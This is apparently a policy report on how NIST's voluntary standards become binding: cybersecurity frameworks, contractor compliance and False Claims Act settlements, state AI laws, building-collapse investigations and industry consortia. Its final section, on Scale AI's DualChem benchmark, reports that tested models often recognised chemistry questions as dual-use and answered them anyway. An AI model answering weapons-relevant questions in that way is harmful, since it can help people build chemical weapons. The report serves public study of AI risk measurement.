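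Critics reply that a document acceptable to thousands of organizations will be too vague for any of them to fail. Version 1.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework contained the outcome "Remote access is managed." In May 2021 criminals got into Colonial Pipeline's systems through an old remote access account that needed only a password, and the company shut down the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast for several days. A company that issued such passwords and kept a list of them could have said it was managing remote access. The water utility in the example could likewise leave the second login step out of its target profile, close every remaining gap and truthfully say it used the framework.

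NIST's recent work on AI and cybersecurity shows how a draft can lose its more specific guidance. In December 2025 NIST published a draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, defending with AI, and resisting attacks that use AI. D2P Magazine reported that more than 6,500 people had joined the group advising on it. The draft gave each outcome a priority of 1, 2 or 3, so that an organization with little money would know where to start.

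NIST received more than 1,400 comments. According to its *Discussion Essay* (2026), people who commented on the priorities mainly asked for clearer terms and definitions, another level, and an explanation of how NIST had chosen the numbers. NIST set out four options, including better definitions and a fourth level, and said it preferred to drop the priorities altogether. Some commenters also proposed minimum standards for things like the privileges of AI agents, but NIST included none in the new wordings it offered for that part of the profile.

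NIST had respectable reasons not to set a ranking itself. A hospital and a shop have different priorities, and a company that combines two profiles could get contradictory instructions. AI also changes so fast that a ranking might soon be wrong. A low priority could make it harder for a security team to get money for something its organization badly needs. But these reasons apply to any ranking for a broad audience, and the small organizations with the least expertise lose the most if NIST leaves the ranking to them. In November 2026, NIST's project page, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as reviewing comments.

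### When developers and the public disagree

Cybersecurity suits this method because a company and its customers mostly want the same thing. Colonial Pipeline also wanted to avoid being hacked, though it may have spent too little on prevention because other people bore part of the cost of the shutdown.

Some AI risks are different because a developer can expect to gain from a release that leaves the public worse off. For example, releasing a hypothetical model would bring its developer and users $500 million in benefits, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, twice the benefits. But the developer is worth $100 billion and cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $100 million. If it receives more than a fifth of the benefits, its expected gain exceeds its expected loss.

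Both sides could sign a framework that calls on developers to identify, measure and manage this risk. They would still disagree about whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough, which NIST leaves the user to decide. More workshops would not help much, because the two sides could understand each other and still want different things. A consensus process also gives a developer no reason to accept a limit that it expects to break.

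The method is more promising for problems where developers and the public broadly agree, such as preventing model theft, stopping attackers from hijacking agents, and reporting incidents in a form that others can use. Several of NIST's 2026 projects address problems of this kind. A framework could also require a developer to state in advance what level of danger would make it hold back a model, without setting that level itself. Outsiders could then see whether the developer kept its word, and regulators or large customers could decide whether the level was strict enough for them.

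## How voluntary standards become requirements

A NIST document becomes compulsory when another body uses its own powers to adopt it. A president can order agencies to follow it, a buyer can write it into a contract, and a legislature can protect companies that comply. The adopting body, not NIST, decides who it applies to and what happens to those who ignore it.

### Orders to federal agencies

The federal information security law, passed in 2002 and updated in 2014, requires agencies to follow FIPS. The 2002 law also ended agency heads' power to grant waivers. One of these standards, FIPS 140, covers products that encrypt data. An accredited private laboratory tests each product, and NIST and its Canadian partner then validate it. Agencies may not use an unvalidated product to protect sensitive data, so vendors that want their business pay for the test. An agency that breaks the rule pays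 no fine, but its inspector general reviews its security every year and reports any failings.

In May 2017 President Trump signed Executive Order 13800, which required every agency head to use the Cybersecurity Framework, and President Biden left the order in place. A president can revoke such an order at any time, whereas the duty to follow FIPS rests on a statute. The framework is also much harder to violate than FIPS 140, because each agency chooses its own targets.

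### Private standards come first

Outside computer security, federal law usually favors private standards over the government's own. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard has to explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, a consensus body must be open, balance competing interests, and give people a fair process and a way to appeal. NIST coordinates this policy but is not itself a consensus body.

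NIST has applied the policy to its own work. When it issued FIPS 140-3 in 2019, it stopped writing most of the requirements itself and instead referred to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which was based on an earlier version of FIPS 140.

The same preference would apply to AI. If a private committee wrote a usable standard for testing frontier models, agencies would have to adopt it or justify using something else, such as the AI center's guidance. This gives frontier developers a reason to write a standard before others do, and they can spare engineers for committees more easily than their critics can.

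### From a NIST page to a machine shop

NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800-171 lists security requirements for private organizations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Revision 2 has 110 requirements. Under requirement 3.13.11, a company that relies on encryption to keep this information secret must use a FIPS-validated product.

Suppose a small machine shop makes brackets for a Navy contractor, which sends it technical drawings. The requirement reaches the shop in four steps:

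1. The Navy puts a standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, in its contract with the main contractor. The clause requires at least the security in SP 800-171, as Cohen Seglias' *Contractor Settles False Claim Allegations Over Cybersecurity Violations* explains.
2. The main contractor has to put the same clause in its contract with the shop, because the shop will handle the drawings.
3. The shop grades itself. It starts with 110 points and subtracts 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it misses. It encrypts the drawings with a product that nobody has validated, which costs it 3 points. Using no encryption would have cost 5.
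4. It enters its score, 107, in a Pentagon database, where one of the shop's own senior managers also has to affirm that it complies. The shop repeats the assessment every three years and the affirmation every year.

A score of 107 is enough for a conditional pass, and the shop has 180 days to switch to a validated product. It may already be using AES correctly, but a contracting officer has no way to inspect the product's code and can only look up whether it has a certificate.

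A company that lies about its score risks a far heavier penalty than losing 3 points. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, without showing that a hacker got in. LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics company, agreed to pay $507,144 over two Navy contracts, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) reports that the company had given itself a perfect 110. Government auditors gave it −170, on a scale from −203 to 110. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* notes that the case began with that audit, not with a whistleblower.

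Suppliers further down the chain are exposed too. Swiss Automation, which machines parts for government contractors, paid about $420,000 to settle claims over how it protected technical drawings, according to Arnold & Porter's *NIST SP Standards Strike Again* (2025). By comparison, Raytheon and Nightwing, which had acquired part of Raytheon's business, agreed to pay $8.4 million (Department of Justice, *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*).

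### Who checks the supplier

The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies and cannot audit them all. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements they had accepted. The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), described in GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Companies with the least sensitive information would assess themselves. Most of those with defense-related information would need a certificate from an accredited private assessor every three years. Government assessors would check the few with the most sensitive information, who have to meet 24 extra requirements. The Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type.

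Self-assessment began in November 2025, and outside certification was due a year later. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended that second phase. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that the costs were driving small businesses away and that there were too few assessors to meet the deadline, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). Under a companion memo, contracting officers were to remove outside certification from solicitations, and from existing contracts when they next came up for changes (Byte Back, 2026). The Pentagon still requires suppliers to meet Revision 2, but for now it relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government audits.

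Davies told a conference in September that more than half of the 1,100-plus responses to the Pentagon's questions favored the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). This is unsurprising because many respondents would have had to pay for certification. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, also blamed a shortage of assessors for raising the price. Davies argued, more persuasively, that a certificate describes a company's security on one day, while attackers keep changing their methods.

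But self-assessment has the same fault, and it lets the company grade itself. Matthew Travis, who runs the body that accredits the assessors, argued that the Pentagon had already tried self-assessment and it had failed (Travis, *The Cyber AB's Response*). He is not neutral, because his organization depends on certification. Still, LOGZONE's two scores were 280 points apart, and the 2019 audit suggests that other companies had problems too. In October the Pentagon's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

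The lawsuits continued despite the pause. On September 1 the Justice Department announced a settlement with Honeywell Aerospace (Shumaker, *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*). The company agreed to pay $2,042,518.80, of which $972,628 was restitution (Department of Justice, *Honeywell Settlement Agreement*, 2026). Because the total is exactly 2.1 times the restitution, a company that expects to be caught would do better to comply, but fewer companies may expect to be caught when there are fewer outside checks.

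### State safe harbors

States can reward companies for following NIST guidance without ordering them to. Under Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a company sued over a data breach has a defense against negligence and similar claims if its written security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or SP 800-171. The company must prove that it conformed, and the defense does not cover claims for breach of contract.

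Texas did something similar for AI in a law that took effect on January 1, 2026. The law bans a few practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $200,000 per violation. A company can escape liability if it found the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or a comparable framework. NIST wrote that profile as a set of suggestions to choose from, so a judge may have trouble deciding how many a company must follow to substantially comply.

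Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to run a risk management program, with NIST's AI framework as one of the benchmarks. It would also have given a legal defense to companies that followed the framework and fixed their own violations. The legislature postponed the act, then repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026), so those provisions never took effect.

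The replacement, SB 26-189, is narrower and due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was on hold because Elon Musk's xAI had sued over the earlier act. The state's attorney general has said he will at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months to comply.

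### Attempts to override the states

Federal politicians have tried several times to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed long moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges.

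In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The override would apply to laws "targeting the development of AI models," and the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). An override worded this way threatens state laws on frontier developers more than laws on how an employer uses AI. The bill would also put existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

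In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a Senate draft would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. By then, Congress had dozens of AI bills before it (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected Colorado's law and California's rules on automated decisions to take effect on January 1. States could therefore still impose requirements, but a company deciding whether to build its compliance program around a state law could not count on the law lasting.

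### Courts, insurers and customers

A NIST standard can also affect a company's liability even if no government has adopted it. In a negligence case, either side can cite the standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, though that evidence isn't conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios even though most of the industry did not supply them, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless.

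Insurers ask applicants about many of the same precautions that NIST lists. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy because the manufacturer had wrongly stated that it required a second login step. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. Large buyers can apply similar pressure, which is why some companies adopted the Cybersecurity Framework.

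Judges need an order to be precise to enforce it. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the Federal Trade Commission's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patient data. The order required a "reasonably designed" security program, and the court found this too vague to enforce. An order to use NIST's AI framework could be thrown out for the same reason.

### Law that nobody voted for

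The machine shop has to follow rules that no legislator wrote. Requirement 3.13.11 refers it to FIPS 140, which refers to an ISO document that the shop must pay to read. NIST invites comments on its drafts, but the shop's owner is unlikely to send any. Critics can reasonably call this lawmaking without the usual safeguards.

The usual reply is that the authority adopting a standard remains accountable for the requirement, and the Pentagon's record supports this. The Pentagon put the clause into its contracts through a formal rule, with public comment. When NIST replaced Revision 2 of SP 800-171 in May 2024, the Pentagon kept its suppliers on the old version. Small companies took their complaints about certification to the Pentagon, which suspended the program.

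The reply is less convincing in Texas, where the law automatically follows the latest version of NIST's profile. The White House has already told NIST to remove topics from its main AI framework. If it ordered similar changes to the profile, it could change a legal defense in Texas without a vote by the state legislature. A state can avoid this by naming a dated version in its law, but it would then have to amend the law to adopt a newer one.

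### What could bind a frontier developer

Most of these routes could reach frontier developers today, but few have a suitable standard to carry.

| Route | How it could reach a frontier developer | Is there a precise standard? |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS | Through sales to federal agencies | For encryption, but not for a model's behavior |
| Federal contracts | As a condition of sale | For protecting information, but not for a model's behavior |
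| Private consensus standards | Through agencies and buyers that adopt them | ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, but sets no limit on dangerous abilities |
| State laws | Directly, while Congress allows it | No, they rely on flexible frameworks or the developer's own promises |
| Courts and insurers | Mostly after something has gone wrong | No, they ask what was reasonable |

Contracts are the most promising place to start. A model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, are a file that a spy could steal, like the machine shop's drawings. An agency could require a developer to protect them with the controls in SP 800-171 and the 24 extra ones meant for skilled, persistent attackers. Those controls might not stop a foreign intelligence service, but an auditor could check whether they were in place. The developer could avoid the requirement by turning the contract down.

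California has the strongest state law for turning voluntary AI standards into requirements. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they incorporate national and international standards, and follow the framework. A violation can cost up to $1 million. If NIST wrote a precise standard, developers would have to explain how they used it. Without such a standard, the state mainly enforces the commitments each company chose to make.

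The AI center's draft guidance covers how to run a benchmark and report the score, but not what score is good enough. Officials would need a passing score to use the Senate's proposed power to block unsafe models, and so would a contracting officer. For agent hijacking, the center could specify a set of attacks, a budget for the attacker and a maximum success rate of, say, 1 percent, which a buyer could put in a contract. Nobody can yet set such a limit for a model's help with biological weapons, because nobody knows how to measure the danger well enough.

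## Investigating building disasters

NIST can compel private parties to cooperate only when it investigates a building failure that killed many people or easily could have. Its investigators can then enter the site, take evidence and summon witnesses. Congress gave NIST these powers in 2002 because the first engineers to study the collapse of the World Trade Center lacked them.

### Why the first inquiry fell short

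NIST had investigated structural failures before, including the 1981 collapse of two hotel walkways in Kansas City that killed 114 people. But it had no power to demand evidence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), not NIST, led the first inquiry in New York, with a team of 23 that was used to inspecting buildings after floods and hurricanes. FEMA gave the team $600,000, and the American Society of Civil Engineers contributed help worth about $500,000.

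The House Committee on Science's *Learning From 9/11* (2002) describes problems with the investigation of the World Trade Center collapse. The team began examining the wreckage on October 7, nearly four weeks after the attacks. By then most of the steel from the upper floors had been sent for recycling, and the city refused to suspend the contract. An independent researcher finally got access to the remaining steel by asking the recycling plant. The owners and insurers feared lawsuits, so the team didn't see the building drawings until January 2002.

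The team also asked for recordings of emergency responders but was refused, according to the House Committee on Science's *The Investigation of the World Trade Center Collapse* (2002). Victims' families wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. The White House supported a bill to grant such powers, with amendments to keep NIST out of what the Office of Management and Budget's *H.R. 4687* (2002) called "an inappropriate regulatory role". President Bush signed the bill on October 1, 2002.

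### Powers and limits

Under the U.S. Congress' *National Construction Safety Team Act* (2002), NIST's director may send a team of NIST staff and outside experts to a failed building, within 48 hours if practicable. After showing credentials and a written notice, its members may:

- enter the site, and any other place that holds debris from it
- inspect records of the building's design, construction and maintenance
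- test the debris and take it away

The director can also issue subpoenas for testimony or evidence. If someone disobeys one, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. The team's work takes priority over other federal investigations, except criminal investigations and those by the NTSB.

The team has to establish the likely technical cause, assess the evacuation and emergency response, and recommend changes. It must publish its report within 90 days of finishing the investigation, but Congress set no deadline for finishing. NIST then has to promote the recommendations and tell Congress each year how far others have carried them out. The Act gives NIST no authority to require anyone to adopt them.

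The Act also extended an older rule to these investigations, so nobody can use any part of a team's report as evidence in a suit for damages. NIST says it also has no authority to find fault or negligence. The National Construction Safety Team Advisory Committee's *NIST NCSTAC 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) refers to an explicit prohibition on determining responsibility. The 2002 Act does not state this prohibition, but it gives the teams only technical questions to answer.

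The NTSB works under rules similar to NIST's. It can issue subpoenas, its recommendations are not binding, and its accident reports cannot be used in damages suits. But the NTSB is an independent agency whose main job is investigating accidents, and the law requires it to investigate plane crashes. NIST is part of the Commerce Department and chooses which disasters to investigate. The Secretary of Transportation must also respond within 90 days to each NTSB recommendation addressed to the department, while the private bodies that write building codes do not have to respond to NIST.

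### How NIST investigated the World Trade Center

NIST announced its own investigation in August 2002, with a planned budget of $16 million, and the Act extended the new powers to that investigation. About 200 experts took part, more than half of them from outside NIST. They interviewed over 1,000 people, collected about 7,000 photographs and 7,000 video segments, and examined 236 pieces of steel. The steel included only 3 percent of the outer columns and 1 percent of the core columns from the floors that had burned, so NIST could not use it to work out how hot the buildings' steel had generally become.

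The investigators relied instead on a chain of computer models:

1. The first simulated each plane's impact and estimated which columns it cut and where it knocked the fireproofing off the steel.
2. The second simulated the spread of the fires.
3. The third calculated how hot each part of the structure became.
4. The fourth calculated how the heated, damaged structure bent and shifted its load.

Each model used the results of the one before, so an error in the estimated impact damage would affect every later model. The team therefore compared the results with photographs, which showed, for example, the outer columns bowing inward before the towers fell.

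NIST also commissioned fire tests on four sections of floor built like those in the towers, with their fireproofing intact. All four carried their full load for about two hours. After the planes hit, the south tower stood for 56 minutes and the north tower for 102.

NIST concluded that the impacts had cut columns and stripped fireproofing from the steel around them. The fires then weakened the bare steel, and the floors sagged and pulled the outer columns inward until they buckled. The towers would probably have remained standing if the impacts had not dislodged so much fireproofing.

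NIST published a draft in June 2005, took comments for about six weeks, and issued the final report in October with 30 recommendations. The full set of reports was about 10,000 pages long.

Public comment had a clearer effect on the separate report about Building 7, a 47-story tower that no plane had hit. In its August 2008 draft, NIST attributed the collapse to fire and calculated that the top 18 stories had taken 40 percent longer to drop out of view than they would have in free fall. David Chandler, a physics teacher, objected that an average could hide a period of free fall, and that video showed one. In its final report that November, NIST agreed that the building had fallen freely for about 2.25 seconds, or eight stories. It explained that the outer columns had already buckled lower down and were providing almost no support. People who believe explosives destroyed the building still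 cite the free fall, but it fits NIST's explanation too.

### Was the model fitted to the answer?

The main technical criticism of the towers report concerns how NIST chose the inputs to its models. The investigators considered less severe, middle and more severe versions of the damage and fires, and kept the more severe ones because those best matched what people had seen and photographed. Critics argued that a model adjusted until it reproduces a collapse cannot prove what caused it.

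NIST answered that it had adjusted the inputs only within physically realistic limits. This is a reasonable way to reconstruct an event that nobody can repeat, but a match with the photographs is weaker evidence when the team chose inputs to produce that match. A stronger check would have used evidence that played no part in setting up the model, which the lost steel from the burned floors could have supplied.

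James Quintiere, a fire scientist who once ran a fire research division at NIST, proposed a different cause. He and two colleagues calculated that fire could have brought down the floors even with the fireproofing in place, because it was too thin. NIST's fire tests are evidence against this, because the test floors survived for longer than the towers stood. However, the furnace could only fit sections up to 35 feet long, and some of the real floors spanned 60 feet. Quintiere also told a House hearing in October 2005 that NIST had not fully used its authority to seek facts.

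The disagreement matters for building codes, which would need to require thicker fireproofing if it was too thin, or better adhesion if the impact knocked it off.

### From recommendation to building code

Most American building law starts as a *model code*, a text that a private organization publishes for governments to adopt. The most widely used is the International Building Code, from the International Code Council (ICC). Anyone can propose a change, committees hear arguments for and against it, and government officials cast the final votes.

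NIST had recommended better ways out of tall buildings. In 2007 the ICC's voters approved a rule requiring an extra stairway in new nonresidential buildings over 420 feet tall. Owners objected to the cost. If a stairway takes 200 square feet on each of 50 floors, the owner loses 10,000 square feet, worth $500,000 a year at a rent of $50 per square foot. The following year the General Services Administration, which manages the federal government's offices, joined the effort to repeal the rule. The voters kept it, though a builder may install specially protected evacuation elevators instead of the extra stairway.

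The 2009 edition contained 23 changes based on NIST's recommendations. One required fireproofing in the tallest buildings to stick about seven times as strongly as before. Others called for glowing exit markings and a protected elevator for firefighters. Later additions brought the total to more than 40.

These changes had no legal force until a state or city adopted the new edition, and states and cities could delete the parts they disliked. The extra stairway is required only in new buildings, so it doesn't help people in older towers. New York City acted separately in 2004, a year before NIST's draft, by passing a law that required office buildings at least 100 feet tall to have sprinklers throughout by 2019.

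### Later investigations

| Disaster | Deaths | Investigation | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center towers, 2001 | Nearly 3,000 | Aug. 2002 to Oct. 2005 | 30 |
| World Trade Center Building 7, 2001 | None | Aug. 2002 to Nov. 2008 | 13, of which 12 repeated earlier ones |
| Station nightclub fire, Rhode Island, 2003 | 100 | Feb. 2003 to June 2005 | 10 |
| Joplin tornado, Missouri, 2011 | 161 | June 2011 to Mar. 2014 | 16 |
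| Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico, 2017 | About 2,975 | Began Feb. 2018 | Not yet final |
| Champlain Towers South, Florida, 2021 | 98 | Began June 2021 | Not yet final |

The Station nightclub caught fire when a band's fireworks ignited foam on the walls. NIST built a replica of part of the club and burned it twice, once with sprinklers and once without. Conditions became deadly within about 90 seconds without sprinklers, but people could have survived with them. NIST recommended sprinklers for all new nightclubs and for existing ones that hold more than 100 people. Rhode Island and the National Fire Protection Association, which writes fire codes, had already begun similar changes in 2003, and NIST's report supported them.

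Before the Joplin investigation, designers of ordinary buildings did not have to plan for tornadoes, partly because nobody had good estimates of the wind speeds to plan for. As a result of the investigation, NIST led the work on maps of the hazard, and the civil engineers' 2022 standard requires designers to consider tornadoes for certain types of building, according to NIST's *National Construction Safety Team Act Annual Report*. The standard came eight years after the recommendations and covers buildings such as hospitals and schools, but not ordinary houses.

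NIST's study of Hurricane Maria covers much more than one building. NIST's *News and Updates* reports more than 1,500 household surveys and 410 interviews with relatives of people who died. The team expects to recommend design rules for the faster winds that mountains cause, and backup power for hospital elevators and air conditioning. The study has already taken more than eight years. The advisory committee attributed some of the delay to the pandemic and contracting problems.

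### Champlain Towers South

Half of a 12-story apartment building near Miami collapsed in the middle of the night after standing for 40 years. There had been no storm or explosion. NIST's investigators considered two dozen explanations, tested full-size copies of parts of the building, and ran computer simulations of the collapse.

NIST (2026) announced its technical findings in June 2026. The collapse began under the pool deck, a concrete slab resting on columns in the garage. About three weeks before the disaster, the slab broke around one column, as if the column had punched through it. A second connection between the slab and a column failed in mid-June. The surrounding slab held the damaged part up, which put more weight on the neighboring columns, and on June 24 their connections failed too. The falling deck damaged two joints in the tower and brought part of it down.

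Witness accounts helped to establish the timing. NIST (2026) described a gate beside the pool deck that jammed three weeks before the collapse because one side had dropped by less than half an inch. Two weeks later it jammed again, with a drop of about an inch. Around the same time, water that had dripped from several places in the garage ceiling began to run down a single column.

The building had been too weak from the start. Its design violated the building codes of the time in serious and widespread ways, the codes themselves had gaps, and the builders did not follow the drawings. Heavy additions to the deck reduced the safety margin further, and corrosion most likely used up the rest.

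Five years is a long time for other apartment owners to wait for such an answer. NIST never found drawings of the building as built and had to reconstruct it without them, as ENR's *NIST Transfers Champlain Towers Collapse Evidence to Local Police* explains. Although NIST had subpoena power, access to public records still helped delay the draft by six or seven months, along with interviews, staffing and complicated tests, according to ENR's *NIST Report on Champlain Towers Collapse Delayed to 2026*. Meanwhile, a judge approved a settlement of more than $1 billion for the victims.

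NIST had expected to complete both open investigations in 2026. In September, the agenda in NIST's *National Construction Safety Team Advisory Committee Meeting Fall 2026* (2026) still included progress reports on both. The Champlain Towers team had identified the cause of the collapse but was still writing its final report and recommendations. The Hurricane Maria team had planned to post its draft reports for public comment that year.

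### Power to learn, but not to order

Congress separated finding the cause of a disaster from deciding what to do about it. This makes NIST's compulsory powers easier for owners to accept, since NIST cannot fine them and plaintiffs cannot use its report as evidence. Owners still have reason to resist, because the ban on using the report does not cover the underlying drawings or the testimony of people who witnessed the failure. The separation also disappoints many of the people most affected, and members of the public have told the advisory committee that they expected the Champlain Towers team to assign responsibility.

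The powers' effect also depends on whether NIST is willing and able to use them. After the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, NIST sent a small team for a first look but did not open a full investigation because it lacked the resources.

NIST's investigations begin only after a building has failed. After the collapse of Champlain Towers killed 98 people, NIST could demand the building's records, but it had no right to inspect the building while it stood. The AI center has no comparable power over a developer, even after an accident.

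## Consortia, cooperative agreements and the risk of capture

NIST cannot order an AI company to help it, so it signs agreements with organizations that volunteer. These are usually *cooperative research and development agreements* (CRADAs), under which a federal laboratory and an outside party share staff, equipment, data and results. CRADAs give NIST expertise it could not afford to hire. They also let companies help write the tests and standards for their own products, which creates a risk of *capture*, where a public body comes to serve the industry it deals with instead of the public.

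### What a CRADA allows

Congress created the CRADA in the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986, because companies were making little use of what federal laboratories invented. The U.S. Code sets the terms. If NIST and a software company wanted to build a filter that protects AI agents from hijacking, the company could contribute engineers, equipment and money, say $400,000. NIST could contribute anything except money. It could use the $400,000 to hire people for the project, and they wouldn't count toward the agency's limits on staff numbers.

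If a NIST employee invents the filter, the company can choose an exclusive license to sell it in a field the two sides agreed on beforehand, such as email software. The government keeps the right to use the filter for free. If the company's engineer invents it alone, the company can keep the patent, and the government can normally use the filter for free too.

NIST cannot disclose trade secrets that the company shares. It may also withhold the project's own findings for up to five years if they would have been confidential business information had they come from the company. This delay makes sense for a new product but less sense for a safety test, because AI models change so fast that five-year-old findings would be useless.

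The law does not treat a CRADA as a purchase, so NIST need not invite competing bids. But it must give special consideration to small firms and prefer firms that will manufacture in the United States. An agency that uses CRADAs must also review its conflict-of-interest rules, including how they cover current or former employees who negotiate the agreements.

Every member of a consortium signs the same agreement with NIST, so members don't need separate contracts with each other. If 280 organizations needed a contract between each pair, they would have to sign 39,060 contracts (280 × 279 / 2).

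### The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence

NIST works this way at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence in Rockville, Maryland, which it founded in 2012 with the state and the local county. The center's staff pick a common problem, such as protecting patient records on doctors' phones, and publish a description for comment. They invite vendors with relevant products to sign a CRADA. The vendors lend products and engineers, and work with the staff to build a working example in the center's laboratory. NIST publishes the design as a guide that anyone can copy.

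One project covered "zero trust" networks, which check every request even if it comes from inside the organization. Twenty-four companies took part, and in 2025 NIST published a guide with 19 example designs. With so many designs, no single vendor could present its product as the government's choice. But a small firm that can't spare an engineer for a long project will not appear in the guide, even if its product is good.

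The arrangement is fairly safe because the center demonstrates products and does not grade them. A reader can also build the design and see whether it works.

### The AI consortium

NIST used the same kind of agreement for AI. In November 2023 it invited organizations to send letters of interest in joining the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with work to start no earlier than December 4, according to the Federal Register (2023). Selected organizations signed a common CRADA and paid $1,000 a year, VentureBeat reported. NIST launched the consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, and membership later passed 280.

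NIST's list of consortium members includes Amazon, Apple, Anthropic and Boeing, trade associations for banks and the software industry, Carnegie Mellon University, nonprofits such as Black in AI and the Center for AI Safety, and a seed company, Beck's Superior Hybrids. OpenAI, Google and Meta also joined, but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not, according to Fortune (2025). xAI later agreed to let the AI center test its models, so a developer can cooperate with the center without belonging to the consortium.

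Five working groups covered generative AI risk management, synthetic content, capability evaluations, safety and security, and *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. NIST published guidance on several of these subjects in 2024, including the generative AI profile that Texas law now refers to. It issued the guidance under its own name and consulted people outside the consortium, so it is hard to say how much the members contributed.

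On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. Existing members could stay if they signed an amendment to their agreement, which NIST had already revised in March 2025 to match the new administration's priorities. NIST announced that the consortium now has six task groups and that one of its aims is to promote American AI. That aim is awkward for a group that also works on how to measure AI, because an honest measurement may show that a foreign model is better.

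One of the task groups will write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST will hand to private standards bodies. Federal agencies must generally prefer private standards to their own, so a text first written by consortium members could end up as a condition in a government contract. Another group, on chemical and biological security, is restarting work from the earlier consortium. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, dated July 2026, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August.

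Under the amended agreement, members may describe the consortium in public only with a paragraph that NIST wrote. If they plan to publish an op-ed, presumably one about the consortium, they are to send NIST the draft for clearance. These rules stop a vendor from advertising its membership as an endorsement. But they also make it harder for a university or civil liberties group in the consortium to warn the public that companies are getting what they want from it.

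### Scale AI and DualChem

The AI center's agreement with Scale AI goes further than the consortium because it gave one company the job of building a test. Scale supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers and governments. FedScoop reported that the institute chose Scale in February 2025 as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on its behalf. Developers of any size could volunteer for the tests, which were to cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, according to CDO Magazine's *US AI Safety Institute Partners with Scale AI on AI Model Testing* (2025).

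The first benchmark, DualChem, came out 20 months later. It has 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as designing molecules and purifying substances. The questions are *dual-use*, meaning that the same answer could help a legitimate researcher or someone making a weapon.

Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Chemistry experts wrote the questions and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), by Scale's research lead. The AI center and other government experts advised on the scope and on how to classify the questions. Fenkell said the data was "held out" so that models could not have seen it. Neither he nor Sehwag said whether Scale, the center or both hold it.

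Scale tested more than 30 models. They averaged about 50 percent, and the best scored about 67 percent. Scale also gave questions to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32 percent on their own and 48 percent with a model's help. This large gain left them roughly level with the average model working alone, so the people may have added little. The models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway.

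These results help fill the gap that the center's own assessments left on chemical weapons. Scale also has experience with such studies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale's research arm, found that novices with AI models did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts.

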